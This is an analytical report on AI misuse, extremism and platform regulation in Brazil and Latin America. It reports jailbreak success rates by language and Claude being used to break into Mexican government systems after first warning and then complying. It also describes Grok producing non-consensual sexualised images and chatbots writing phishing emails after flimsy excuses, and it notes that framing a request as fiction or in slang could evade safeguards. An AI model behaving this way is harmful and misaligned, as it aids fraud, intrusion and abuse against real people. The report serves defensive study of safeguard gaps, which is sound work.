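The school attacks drew the largest police response. Between January and April 2023, attackers killed or injured more than fifteen people. Schurig describes adolescents who wore balaclavas and neo-Nazi clothing. The justice ministry ordered platforms to remove content that glorified the attacks. Police arrested adults who had encouraged violence, as well as teenagers and some of their guardians.

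Attackers struck again at a school in Paraná in June and at one in São Paulo in October. These attacks don't prove that the response failed, because some of the 380 arrests may have prevented others. But school attacks tend to come in clusters, partly because attackers imitate each other, so the number would probably have fallen after April even without police action. A count of attacks is not enough to separate the effect of the arrests from that expected decline.

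A federal court in Espírito Santo ordered the suspension of Telegram on 26 April 2023 because the company had not handed over data on members of a neo-Nazi channel (The Brazilian Report, 2023). Investigators had found that the Aracruz attacker interacted with the channel. Telegram replied that it could not recover the data because the group no longer existed. Three days later, an appeals judge restored the service but kept a daily fine on the company. The judge found it unreasonable to cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

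There is little sign that the suspension damaged the extremist groups. When Schurig looked for material about the Turkish attack in August 2024, she found it in groups and channels she had identified in 2022, when she was monitoring 46 of them. Telegram had not permanently removed those groups in almost two years, despite a suspension, a fine and a public report about them. But *The Dark Side of the Telegram* credits court orders and moderation with closing some groups, so sustained pressure on particular groups may work better than blocking the whole app.

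Later operations have focused on individuals. The 14 people charged in Santa Catarina allegedly belonged to an organization that was active in four states and included police officers and a lawyer (TNOnline, *MP denuncia 14 integrantes de grupo neonazista que contava com policiais*, 2026). In Rio Grande do Sul, a court convicted the band leader of criminal association and discrimination for producing and distributing Nazi propaganda online (Correio do Povo, *Líder de banda neonazista é condenado a 11 anos e 7 meses*). The Federal Police also carried out searches there in September (Nogueira, *Operação da PF mira apologia ao nazismo e preconceito em ambientes digitais*, 2026).

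In the August 2026 case, police may have stopped an attack before it happened. The case began with a report by CiberLab, the justice ministry's cyber operations laboratory (Maia and Massei, 2026, *Grupo planejava explodir prédio durante debate presidencial*). Police said that the group planned to place explosives in a building that was to host a presidential debate, and they seized firearms, knives and notes that referred to Nazism. The eight suspects were aged 19 to 31. Police had not treated the case as terrorism at that stage and were still trying to establish how far the plans had advanced (Peduzzi, 2026, *PCDF investiga suspeitos de planejar atentados no período eleitoral*), so it is too early to say whether the group would have carried out an attack or was only fantasising about one.

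### Is there evidence that these groups use AI?

Extremists elsewhere have used chatbots. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to local police. The evidence that groups working in Spanish or Portuguese use AI is weaker, and much of it shows what they could do with it rather than what they have done.

| Possible use | Evidence in Spanish or Portuguese | How strong it is |
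|---|---|---|
| Translation | Videos celebrating Brazilian attackers, with English that looked machine-translated | A probable case |
| Planning an attack | Manuals, maps and 3D models in the August 2026 investigation, with no chatbot mentioned | No confirmed use |
| Writing hate speech | Models write it in Portuguese when researchers use jailbreaks | A warning from tests |
| Generating music or images | Possible with current tools | A warning only |

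The translated videos are the closest thing to a confirmed case of AI use. In videos featuring Brazilian teenagers, Schurig noticed English phrases that seemed, from their wording, to be automatic translations. Ordinary translation software could have produced them. Such software generally translates whatever a user enters, so a chatbot's refusal would have made no difference.

In the August 2026 case, police said the suspects shared explosives manuals, architectural plans and three-dimensional models of buildings in central Brasília. The police accounts so far don't establish whether the group used a chatbot. A chatbot could have helped produce some of this material, but the group could also have copied the files from the internet. Police seized the suspects' devices to look for more evidence, which might later include conversations with a chatbot.

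Hate speech is a greater concern, because the MiJaBench jailbreaks got many models to write it in Portuguese. But neo-Nazis already had plenty of racist text before AI. Generating large amounts of text might help an influence campaign, which needs hundreds of accounts with different voices, more than a cell of 19 people who already share the same views.

Music could become a more practical use of AI. One person can already run several bands under different names, and a song generator would let him release far more albums. The criteria Monteiro lists for the Stop Hate Brasil survey, such as lyrics, covers, symbols and links to record labels, would identify a band as neo-Nazi whether or not its songs were AI-generated, but wouldn't show how many of the songs were.

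AI assistance would matter most if it removed a real obstacle, and for Brazilian groups one obstacle may be reading the English manuals they already circulate. A chatbot could translate a manual and, more importantly, answer questions about it. The harmful material in such a request would be in English, the language in which safeguards have had the most training and testing. The request would be harder to detect if the user described his plan from scratch in Brazilian slang or said he was writing a novel.

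Confirming that an extremist network used AI normally requires chat records from a seized device or a disclosure by an AI company. An ordinary Telegram post isn't enough, because readers usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a few lines of Portuguese. Known cases will therefore lag behind actual use, perhaps by years when courts keep the evidence sealed. At least ten of the open propaganda investigations that Schurig found were secret.

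### OpenAI's limits on information about attacks

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter rules on violence for ChatGPT, but it has not published evidence of how well they work in Spanish or Portuguese. ChatGPT would answer questions about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators more sparingly, including when the facts are public. It would no longer reconstruct an attack, including the attacker's weapons and how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Users can still ask about victims, affected communities and warning signs. OpenAI planned to introduce the changes over the following weeks.

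ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions look harmless. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as behavior, and adults it misclassifies as teenagers can verify their age.

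The rules suit fans of school attackers better than organized neo-Nazis. These fans collect and compare details about killers, which is much of what ChatGPT will now decline to help with, while a neo-Nazi band doesn't need a reconstruction of an attack. The limits will also inconvenience some researchers and journalists. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that people bring up violence for many reasons, including to understand the news.

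ChatGPT can withhold details of an attack only if it recognizes that the user is asking about one. Columbine is famous almost everywhere, but two of Brazil's best-known school attacks took place in Suzano and Aracruz, names also long associated with the pulp industry. The company Suzano is one of the world's largest pulp producers and has a mill in Aracruz. A vague question about what happened in either place could have nothing to do with violence, but a model whose training data mentioned the names mostly in business news might miss a question about the killings.

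Detecting a fixation on violence also requires understanding idioms. Brazilian students call skipping school *matar aula*, literally "kill class". A good model can interpret the phrase correctly, but a cheaper classifier that screens every conversation might not, and a teenager who used the phrase often could temporarily lose his account. The classifier could also miss coded or joking references to a real attack. Neither error rate can be estimated from English data alone.

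Europa Press' *ChatGPT limitará la información que ofrece sobre ataques masivos* (2026) explained the new rules to Spanish-speaking readers, but neither it nor the GPT-5.6 system card gives results by language. Buyers, parents and regulators in Latin America therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT recognizes a dangerous conversation as reliably in Portuguese as in English.

OpenAI did disclose that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. At the daily rate OpenAI announced in August, Brazilians sent ChatGPT nearly 20 billion messages that quarter. Even if all 200 referrals had concerned Brazil, that would be about one for every 100 million Brazilian messages. With events this rare, a low number of referrals from a country could mean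 that few users there were dangerous or that the system missed most of the dangerous ones.

OpenAI intends to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027. Referral counts by country would be of little use without an estimate of how many dangerous conversations the system missed. It would be more useful to test ChatGPT on worrying and harmless conversations written by native speakers of Mexican Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, and to publish the share of each kind that it ended.

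## What AI misuse has been documented, and was language the cause?

In most of the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the same request or post would probably have succeeded in English too. The apps that students used to undress classmates in photographs had no safeguard against it. Grok's image tool sexualised pictures of women just as readily for English speakers, and an attacker was able to use Claude against Mexican government bodies even after it had recognised the danger in Spanish. Language or local knowledge plausibly mattered for scam ads about Brazilian benefits and for some election fakes. However, written misuse, where language should matter most, is also the hardest to document.

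### How to tell whether language was the cause

Nobody can repeat a crime in another language to see whether the safeguards would have stopped it. But test results can set a minimum for how often they would have. Under one jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 19% of requests in Spanish and 6% in English. Even if every request that worked in English also worked in Spanish, 13 of every 19 Spanish successes, or 68%, would have failed in English. In general, the minimum share is

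(p − e) / p

where p is the success rate in Spanish or Portuguese and e is the rate in English. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rates of 11.4% and 11.3%, the minimum is only about 1%. The true share could be higher, because different requests may succeed in each language.

Persistence makes language less important. The table applies the Sonnet 4 rates to a user who keeps trying, assuming that each attempt is independent.

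| Attempts | At least one success, English | At least one success, Spanish | Minimum share of Spanish successes that would have failed in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 19% | 68% |
| 10 | 46% | 88% | 47% |
| 30 | 84% | 99.8% | 15% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time. Still, a gap that protects English speakers from a casual fraudster may do little to protect them from one who spends a month trying.

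The known cases are also a biased sample that probably understates the role of language. Fact-checkers can find a fake video because it is public, and they can often recognize AI from the picture or sound, but a WhatsApp message contains no such clue about whether a chatbot wrote it.

With those limits in mind, the likely answers are as follows.

| Case | Would the safeguards have worked in English? | Group |
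|---|---|---|
| Scam ads for Brazilian benefits | Perhaps more often | Language plausibly mattered |
| Election fakes of Brazilian journalists | Perhaps more often | Language plausibly mattered |
| AI-generated "voters" on TikTok | Probably not | Weak in every language |
| Grok's sexualised images | No | Weak in every language |
| Intrusion into Mexican government systems | Probably not | Weak in every language |
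| Undressing apps used in schools | No | No safeguard |
| Voice cloning with many commercial tools | No | Little or no safeguard |

### Fraud in Brazil and Mexico

In January 2025, fraudsters exploited a public argument in Brazil over a false rumor that the government would tax Pix payments. NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found 1,770 scam ads on Meta's platforms in less than two weeks. About 70% of them used AI-manipulated media, often a deepfake, which is an AI-made or altered recording of a real person saying or doing something they never did. Many showed a well-known congressman. The ads promised money from real or invented government programmes to people who first paid a fee, much like the fake central bank notice.

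Recognizing such an ad takes Portuguese and local knowledge, so this is the fraud case where language most plausibly mattered. But Meta's rules were lenient in English too. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, and it banned advertisers only when its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher. That threshold could still favor English speakers if the software gives lower scores to fraud in Portuguese, but Meta has not published the data needed to check.

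In October 2025, police in Rio Grande do Sul arrested four people over Instagram ads that used deepfakes of the model Gisele Bündchen and other celebrities. One ad offered free suitcases to anyone who paid for shipping. Investigators traced more than 20 million reais (about $4 million) in suspicious funds, but most victims had lost less than 100 reais and never complained, which shows why small frauds can last so long. Better moderation of reports in Portuguese would help little when victims don't file them, although software that recognizes a celebrity's face would work in any language.

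Official loss figures don't show how much of this fraud involves AI. Pix fraud caused losses of about 4.9 billion reais in 2024, 70% more than a year earlier, according to central bank data. That total includes losses from stolen phones, fake shops and ordinary phone scams. The suspicious funds in the Bündchen case equal about 0.4% of that total. AI's share of all Pix fraud could be many times larger, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

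Mexico's fraud statistics have the same limitation. The best-known Mexican examples are videos in which Claudia Sheinbaum seems to recommend an investment scheme. She warned the public about one in January 2024, when she was a presidential candidate, and more appeared after she took office. Fraudsters have made similar videos of politicians and billionaires in English for years, so an English version probably wouldn't have had much more trouble getting online.

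Voice cloning scams are even harder to count, because victims are usually left with only their memory of a relative's voice on a call. The tools are easier to examine. In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports assessed six voice cloning products and found that four had no technical barrier to cloning someone's voice without consent. With some, users only had to tick a box saying they had permission, which is as easy to do in Mexico as in the United States.

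Chatbots' safeguards against writing fraudulent messages have failed in English too. In 2025, Reuters reporters working with a Harvard researcher got several leading chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Some refused at first but complied after the reporters offered a flimsy excuse. The reporters didn't test Spanish or Portuguese. A fraudster writing in Portuguese might have needed fewer excuses, but one writing in English would usually have got the emails too.

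### Sexual deepfakes in schools

In a presentation to Congress, SaferNet, which runs Brazil's main hotline for online crime, reported cases of sexual deepfakes in schools in ten of the country's 27 states, counting the Federal District. A casebook by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026), an alliance of digital rights groups, includes a survey that identified 173 victims. It also lists police investigations in two neighboring states. In Mato Grosso do Sul, someone allegedly made and sold fake nude pictures of teenagers at a school, and in Mato Grosso the targets were girls at private schools.

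These counts are far too low to serve as estimates. SaferNet searched the complaints its hotline received in 2024 and 2025 for the words "inteligência artificial" and found only 95, 12 of them about one website. A frightened student would be more likely to write that a boy had made a fake picture of her than to name the technology. The hotline received 87,689 new complaints about all kinds of online crime in 2025, 28.4% more than the year before (Cruz, 2026, *SaferNet*), but the increase can't be attributed to AI.

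A later study by SaferNet (2026) shows how easily one can overstate AI's role. Of the 264 web addresses in its initial sample, 139 (52.7%) involved crimes against children, but the analysts labeled only 24 of them "deepfakes of children or adolescents". A larger category of 125 covers sexual abuse material in general, some of it artificial. In 95 cases the content had already disappeared, either because someone had acted against at least some of it or because its owners had taken it down.

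Global Voices' *A warning on how AI and deepfakes can become an ’excessive risk‘* (2026) cites a survey by the company Security Hero, which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were sexually explicit and that 99% of the people targeted were women. Those figures describe 2023, before political deepfakes became so cheap to make, so the sexually explicit share may have fallen.

Language can't explain the school cases. The user of an undressing app uploads a photograph and presses a button, often without typing a word. The app is built to produce the harmful image, so it has no refusals that Spanish or Portuguese could weaken. English-speaking countries have the same problem. Vucense, a technology site, relays a worldwide count of at least 600 victims and about 90 affected schools in 28 countries, with nearly 30 cases in North America. The Brazilian survey's 173 victims would be more than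 a quarter of that total, probably more because researchers looked thoroughly in Brazil than because the abuse is especially common there.

Platforms have a chance to stop people from finding these apps. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the app CrushAI, which had repeatedly got ads past Meta's review, including ads in English. Stricter review in Portuguese would help Brazilian students, but a determined classmate could still find the app through a search engine or a Telegram group.

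### Grok and the response in Brazil

Around the end of 2025, users of X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit it to show her in a bikini or less clothing. Grok then posted the edited picture publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

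One of the women was a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had posted a picture of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to edit people into bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21. The requests were plain and used no jailbreak, and Grok carried them out in English all day, so Brazilians were not missing a stronger safeguard that existed in English.

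X announced limits in mid-January. That month, Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and national consumer secretariat jointly told the company to stop Grok from producing such images. In February they judged its response insufficient because their own staff still found failures in tests.

xAI's repair seems to have been poor in English too, so the company probably didn't create a large gap between languages by fixing the English version first. After the new limits took effect, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok with pictures of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts, including many that said the person had not consented. The Brazilian authorities didn't publish a comparable rate, so there may still be a smaller gap.

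### Brazil's October 2026 election

The most detailed count of AI in a Latin American election comes from Brazil's VigIA, a tracker run by the fact-checking agency Lupa with an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas. The team runs suspicious posts through three detection tools, and researchers review the results. *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) reports that they had examined 972 items published between 16 August and 28 September and confirmed AI in 920.

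| Result | Items | Share of the 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 554 | 60% |
| Deepfakes posted by candidates or parties | 29 | 3% |
| Items without an AI label | 549 | 60% |
| Items promoting a candidate | 414 | 45% |
| Items showing President Lula | 379 | 41% |
| Items showing his rival Flávio Bolsonaro | 190 | 21% |

The 920 items are a minimum, because the tracker could not see private WhatsApp messages and about half of the 1,941 suspicious posts it had flagged were still waiting for analysis. The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) reported that by 24 October, the day before the runoff, the count had reached 1,423 and 54% of the items had no label. This implies that only about 44% of the 503 newly counted items lacked one. Labelling may have improved, or the researchers may have reached a different part of their backlog.

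Most of the unlabeled items came from outside the campaigns, and electoral courts have much more trouble identifying anonymous users than fining candidates. Official candidate accounts posted 24.5% of the items, or about 225. If these are the same accounts that Lupa counts as candidates and parties elsewhere, about a third of their AI posts had no label, compared with about two thirds of everyone else's.

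Several other counts also show rapid growth, though each measures something different:

- Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) relays Lupa's finding of a 308% increase, which means about four times as much.
- A study by Lupa and the college FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, and detection tools often missed them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).
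- Another observatory found 112 imitations of Lula's face or voice before the official campaign, about one in four of the AI items it recorded (Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA*).
- Researchers identified 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a rise of 356% in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*.

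Court decisions also depend on how willing politicians are to sue each other. At the start of September, one electoral court ruling on deepfakes could have affected more than 50 pending cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

Brazilians would probably have seen many of these posts even if the campaign had been in English. American politicians and parties publish deepfakes too. In October 2025, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee posted one of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, with a small AI label, and X left it up. Automatic labels rely largely on hidden data that an image or video tool attaches to a file, and a screen recording loses that data whatever language is spoken in the video.

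Fakes of journalists are more likely to reflect a language gap. Bezerra lists them among the most frequent deepfakes, along with videos of celebrities who seem to endorse a candidate. A moderator in Dublin might recognize a CNN presenter but not the presenter of a regional news programme in Pernambuco. Video tools have the same problem, since they can hardly refuse to imitate someone they don't recognize as a real person. But no one has compared these fakes in the two languages, and the moderator mostly lacks local knowledge rather than language skills.

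Automatic detection could also be weaker in Portuguese. A tool that looks for flaws in lighting or skin should work in any language, but one trained on English voices may misjudge a speaker from Bahia. This could explain the missed fakes in the study by Lupa and FAAP, but the simpler explanation that video generators have improved faster than detectors fits equally well.

The invented voters on TikTok show that a video can mislead without imitating a real person. In August, *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026) reported that AI-made videos of people declaring their vote for president had 7.4 million views. A request for a video of a market trader saying whom she will vote for looks like harmless fiction, and a tool that refused it in English would also have to refuse much advertising and drama. The deception comes from posting the video without a label. TikTok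 might detect it by finding a network of accounts that all post such "voters", whatever language the voters speak.

About a quarter of the 920 items were humor or satire, as were 39% of the items showing Lula. A platform that removed every AI video of a politician would therefore remove many jokes. Most of the electoral court's judges took a similar view, holding that a deepfake must be realistic, and the court did not punish Flávio Bolsonaro's party over an AI video of his father (Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*).

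Lula won the runoff on 25 October. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) describes avatars of fake political analysts, but also old-fashioned lies about the reliability of the vote and campaigns harmed by the platforms' technical errors. The counts of AI posts don't show whether any post changed a vote.

### Colombia and Peru

Colombia and Peru also elected presidents in 2026, but neither seems to have a published count as detailed as Lupa's. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free expression organization, took part in a study of AI in Latin American elections, covering campaigns, election administration and public participation. The study describes both fraudulent deepfakes and useful applications, but it doesn't count posts, so it can't be used to compare how common they are in each country.

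A low count of fakes from Lima would be hard to interpret. Lupa had three detection tools, a university laboratory and a team of reviewers, but still reviewed only half of its suspicious posts before the first round. A country without such a team would record fewer fakes even if it had more of them. Peru's campaign also reached people in Quechua, which has far fewer moderators and detection tools than Spanish. A language gap is therefore more plausible there than in most of the cases above, but there is no documented case to test this on.

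### The intrusion into Mexican government systems

In February 2026, the Israeli security company Gambit Security announced that an unknown attacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Gambit had found records of the attacker's conversations with Claude, in which the prompts were in Spanish. According to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal (2026), the activity began in December 2025 and continued for about a month. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and government employees' credentials. Mexico has far fewer than 195 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer records must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

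Gambit's later accounts differ somewhat. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, mentions at least ten bodies, including a financial institution. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* counts nine government organizations and extends the period to mid-February. It also cites Gambit's estimate that Claude carried out about 75% of the commands the attacker ran on remote systems.

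The parties disagree about what happened:

| Party | What it said |
|---|---|
| Gambit | The attacker breached the federal tax authority, the electoral institute and several state and city bodies. Claude first warned of malicious intent, then complied. ChatGPT supplied further help. |
| Anthropic | It investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Claude occasionally refused even after the attacker had got past its safeguards. |
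| OpenAI | Its tools refused requests that broke its rules, and it banned the accounts. |
| Electoral institute | It had found no breach or unauthorized access in recent months. |
| State of Jalisco | Nobody had breached its systems, and only federal networks were affected. |
| Federal digital agency | It did not comment on the breaches and said cybersecurity was a priority. |

The tax authority and several of the other bodies didn't respond to Bloomberg at first. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but it isn't clear that they meant this attack. Anthropic's statement makes it very likely that someone misused Claude against Mexican targets. The reported amount of stolen data and list of victims come mainly from Gambit, which had a reason to attract attention because it published its research on the day it announced $61 million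 in funding. The denials aren't conclusive either, since an institution may be slow to discover a breach or reluctant to admit one.

OpenAI and Gambit may both be right about ChatGPT, because a model can refuse openly criminal requests and still answer technical questions that a network administrator might ask.

The evidence suggests that Spanish wasn't the cause. Claude understood the requests well enough to warn the user about them, so its refusal training had carried over to Spanish. The attacker succeeded by persisting, so any language gap in single attempts matters less. Anthropic's newest models in December 2025 were from the 4.5 generation. Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no language gap under jailbreaks, although those tests weren't about hacking.

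Attackers have also misused Claude in cases where nobody has suggested Spanish played a part. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That November, the company disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded.

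Account monitoring was arguably the bigger failure. Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks, and Anthropic apparently banned the accounts only after Gambit discovered the operation. Commands are written in code, so a monitor doesn't need good Spanish to flag them. Anthropic told Bloomberg that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that can disrupt misuse. If these resemble OpenAI's activation classifiers, the language of the prompt should have little effect on them.

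### Operations that AI companies caught

The companies' own threat reports are evidence that they can detect misuse in Spanish. In February 2025, OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write Spanish articles critical of the United States. News outlets in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published some of them, sometimes as sponsored content. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to an Iranian influence operation that wrote posts in English and Spanish. The same report covered a job scam, apparently based in Cambodia, whose recruitment messages were in six languages, including Spanish.

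Refusal training had not stopped any of the three operations. An article that criticizes American policy is ordinary journalism, and an offer of well-paid online work is an ordinary advertisement. OpenAI's investigators caught the operations by looking at accounts and patterns of behavior, and the Spanish text didn't prevent that. But they caught the Chinese operation too late to keep its articles out of the newspapers.

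These successes only partly answer the worry about local fraud. All three operations came from outside Latin America and also worked in English, so the English material may have led investigators to the Spanish. A fraudster in Recife who writes only in Portuguese, about a service that only Brazilians use, would give them no such lead. He would also be less interesting to a company that wants to publicize its work against foreign governments and large scam centers.

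Companies choose which cases to publish, so a missing case can mean that they caught nobody, caught somebody but didn't publish it, or noticed nothing. The Mexican intrusion became public because an outside firm happened to find the attacker's conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic could test whether they miss more misuse in Portuguese than in English by having native speakers run harmless imitations of local frauds on test accounts in both languages and recording how long each account stayed open.

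## What does the law in the region require, and is it enforced?

Brazil has the region's most demanding rules for platforms and AI services, and most of them took effect in 2026. They make companies liable for some harmful posts and require safeguards on chatbots that children use. But they don't appear to require any company to test those safeguards in Portuguese, employ moderators who know Brazilian Portuguese, or disclose whether it does either. Peru has an AI regulation with weak penalties, and Chile, Colombia and Mexico have mostly produced bills. Enforcement in Brazil is easiest to see in elections, because the agency responsible for most of the other rules hasn't yet specified many of the details.

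### When platforms are liable in Brazil

From 2014, Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, made a company liable for a user's post only if it ignored a specific court order to remove it. *From Shield to Scrutiny* (Massaro and Reis, 2025) notes that there were already two exceptions, one of them for intimate images shared without consent.

On 26 June 2025, the Supreme Court (STF) decided by eight votes to three that this protection was too broad, according to STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. It declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it did too little to protect fundamental rights and democracy. After thirteen requests for clarification, the court settled the final wording on 17 June 2026. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford database of liability laws, summarises the result.

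| Content | When the company can be liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and other unlawful content | It leaves the content up after a notice, unless a careful review finds reasonable doubt that it is unlawful |
| Paid ads, boosted posts and artificial distribution | Even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in good time |
| Listed serious crimes that circulate on a large scale | Its prevention or removal measures fail systemically |
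| Defamation and other offenses against honor | It ignores a court order |
| Private messages, email and closed video calls | It ignores a court order |

Three of these rules could apply to the Recife fraudster's fake central bank notice, depending on how he distributes it. If he posts it for free, Facebook becomes liable only after somebody reports it. If he pays to promote it, the court presumes Facebook is at fault from the start. If he sends it to individuals over WhatsApp, the old rule still applies. The new presumption would have covered the 1,770 scam ads NetLab found in January 2025, but the ruling generally applies only from 5 August 2025.

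The list of serious crimes includes terrorism, incitement to discrimination, encouraging suicide or self-harm, crimes against women, child sexual abuse, human trafficking and attacks on democracy, but not fraud. A single post is not enough to prove a systemic failure. In *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, Justice Dias Toffoli defines adequate measures as those that provide the highest level of safety the state of the art allows for that kind of service.

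That definition could indirectly require safeguards to work in Portuguese. A platform whose hate speech filter worked well in English but missed common Brazilian slurs would have trouble arguing that it offered the highest level of safety available. But the ruling doesn't mention language, so a judge or regulator would have to interpret it that way.

Companies had 60 days to implement the duties on serious crimes. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* counts the 60 days from 18 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 17 August, the day after official election advertising began. The law firm also notes that the court left open questions such as how long a platform has to respond to a notice and what a valid notice must contain.

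The ruling is about content that users publish. When ChatGPT writes the fake notice in a private conversation, the text is arguably OpenAI's product rather than a user's post, so the ruling gives little guidance on what a chatbot must refuse.

### Two decrees and a new regulator

President Lula signed two decrees on 20 May 2026 that turn much of the ruling into administrative duties. They have been in force since 20 July, according to the law firm BMA's *Novas regras do Marco Civil da Internet entram em vigor* (2026). The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), one of the three bodies that had ordered X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images, enforces them.

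The first decree, *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), requires platforms to have a legal representative in Brazil, keep a permanent channel for reports, explain their decisions to the people affected and publish annual reports on notices and advertising. They must also keep records of every ad and advertiser for a year. Private messages are again largely exempt.

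The decree doesn't address the language of moderation, but platforms must give the authorities the data needed to check whether measures against serious crimes work. ANPD could use this power, without a new law, to ask how often a filter misses incitement to racism in Brazilian Portuguese.

It is less clear what ANPD could do about a bad answer. The decree sets no fines and refers instead to the penalties in the Marco Civil, which go up to 10% of a group's Brazilian revenue. Those penalties were written for breaches of the law's privacy provisions, so a company fined for poor moderation could reasonably argue in court that they don't apply.

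Parts of the decree were also out of date before it took effect. It presumes that platforms are responsible for unlawful ads, but a month after its publication the Supreme Court changed this to a presumption of fault, which platforms can rebut. In September, BMA still described platforms as strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, although the court had explicitly ruled out strict liability.

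The second decree comes closest to legally requiring AI models to refuse certain requests. Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) bans online services from using AI to create or alter intimate content of other people, and it requires AI services to identify and block requests for such content. It plainly makes undressing apps illegal, and it probably covers the bikini edits that Grok made, because its definition includes partial nudity and sexualised contexts.

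A service can't block such requests in Brazil unless it recognizes how Brazilians phrase them, so the duty implies some competence in Portuguese. But ANPD still has to specify the safeguards, and it may scale them to an app's traffic and risk. It could require tests with Brazilian slang or accept a general statement that the service has a filter.

The decree requires platforms to remove intimate images within two hours of a notice from the victim or her representative, and to block new uploads of the same file. The limit is six hours for other clearly illegal content that targets women, and 24 hours for remaining cases of online violence against women. These limits apply regardless of how many Portuguese-speaking moderators a company has. There is no similar limit for a fake Pix notice.

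### Protection of children

The Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, known as ECA Digital, is the strictest of the Brazilian laws already in force. It took effect on 17 March 2026 and also covers companies based abroad, according to Machado Meyer's *Factsheet ECA Digital*. It applies to any digital product that is aimed at minors or that they are likely to use, which is broad enough to include general chatbots and social networks.

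Companies must take reasonable steps, starting with product design, to keep minors away from sexual exploitation, harassment, encouragement of self-harm, pornography and several other harms. Services with pornographic content must check ages and can't rely on users to state their own age. Social media accounts of children up to 16 must be linked to a guardian's account. When a victim, a prosecutor or a children's rights organization reports content that violates a child's rights, the company must remove it without waiting for a court order. Journalism is exempt, and the person who posted the content can appeal.

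*Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) requires Portuguese only for parental controls and for the reports that services with more than a million registered minors in Brazil must publish every six months. These reports must include the number of complaints, the amount of moderation by type, and the methods and results of the services' risk assessments. A company could meet the reporting duty by publishing a report in Portuguese about a filter that it tested only in English.

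Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) adds duties for chatbots that minors are likely to use. These chatbots must make clear that they are artificial and must not manipulate minors. Their providers must also assess the risks to minors' health and safety and add safeguards. This risk assessment is the closest Brazilian law comes to a general duty to test a chatbot, and ANPD will write the details. The decree doesn't require the assessment to be in Portuguese, though an assessment that ignored how Brazilian teenagers talk about self-harm would be poor. One of the decree's principles calls for specific measures for Indigenous children but doesn't mention their languages.

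The penalties start with a warning and up to 30 days to fix the problem. ANPD can then fine a company up to 10% of its group's revenue in Brazil. If there is no such revenue, the fine is between 10 and 1,000 reais per registered user. An undressing app with 20,000 Brazilian users and no declared income could face a fine of 200,000 to 20 million reais. The law also sets a limit of 50 million reais (about $10 million) per violation, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether that limit covers the revenue-based fine. If it does, the most that the largest companies could be fined per violation is far less than 10% of their revenue in Brazil. Only a court can suspend or ban a service.

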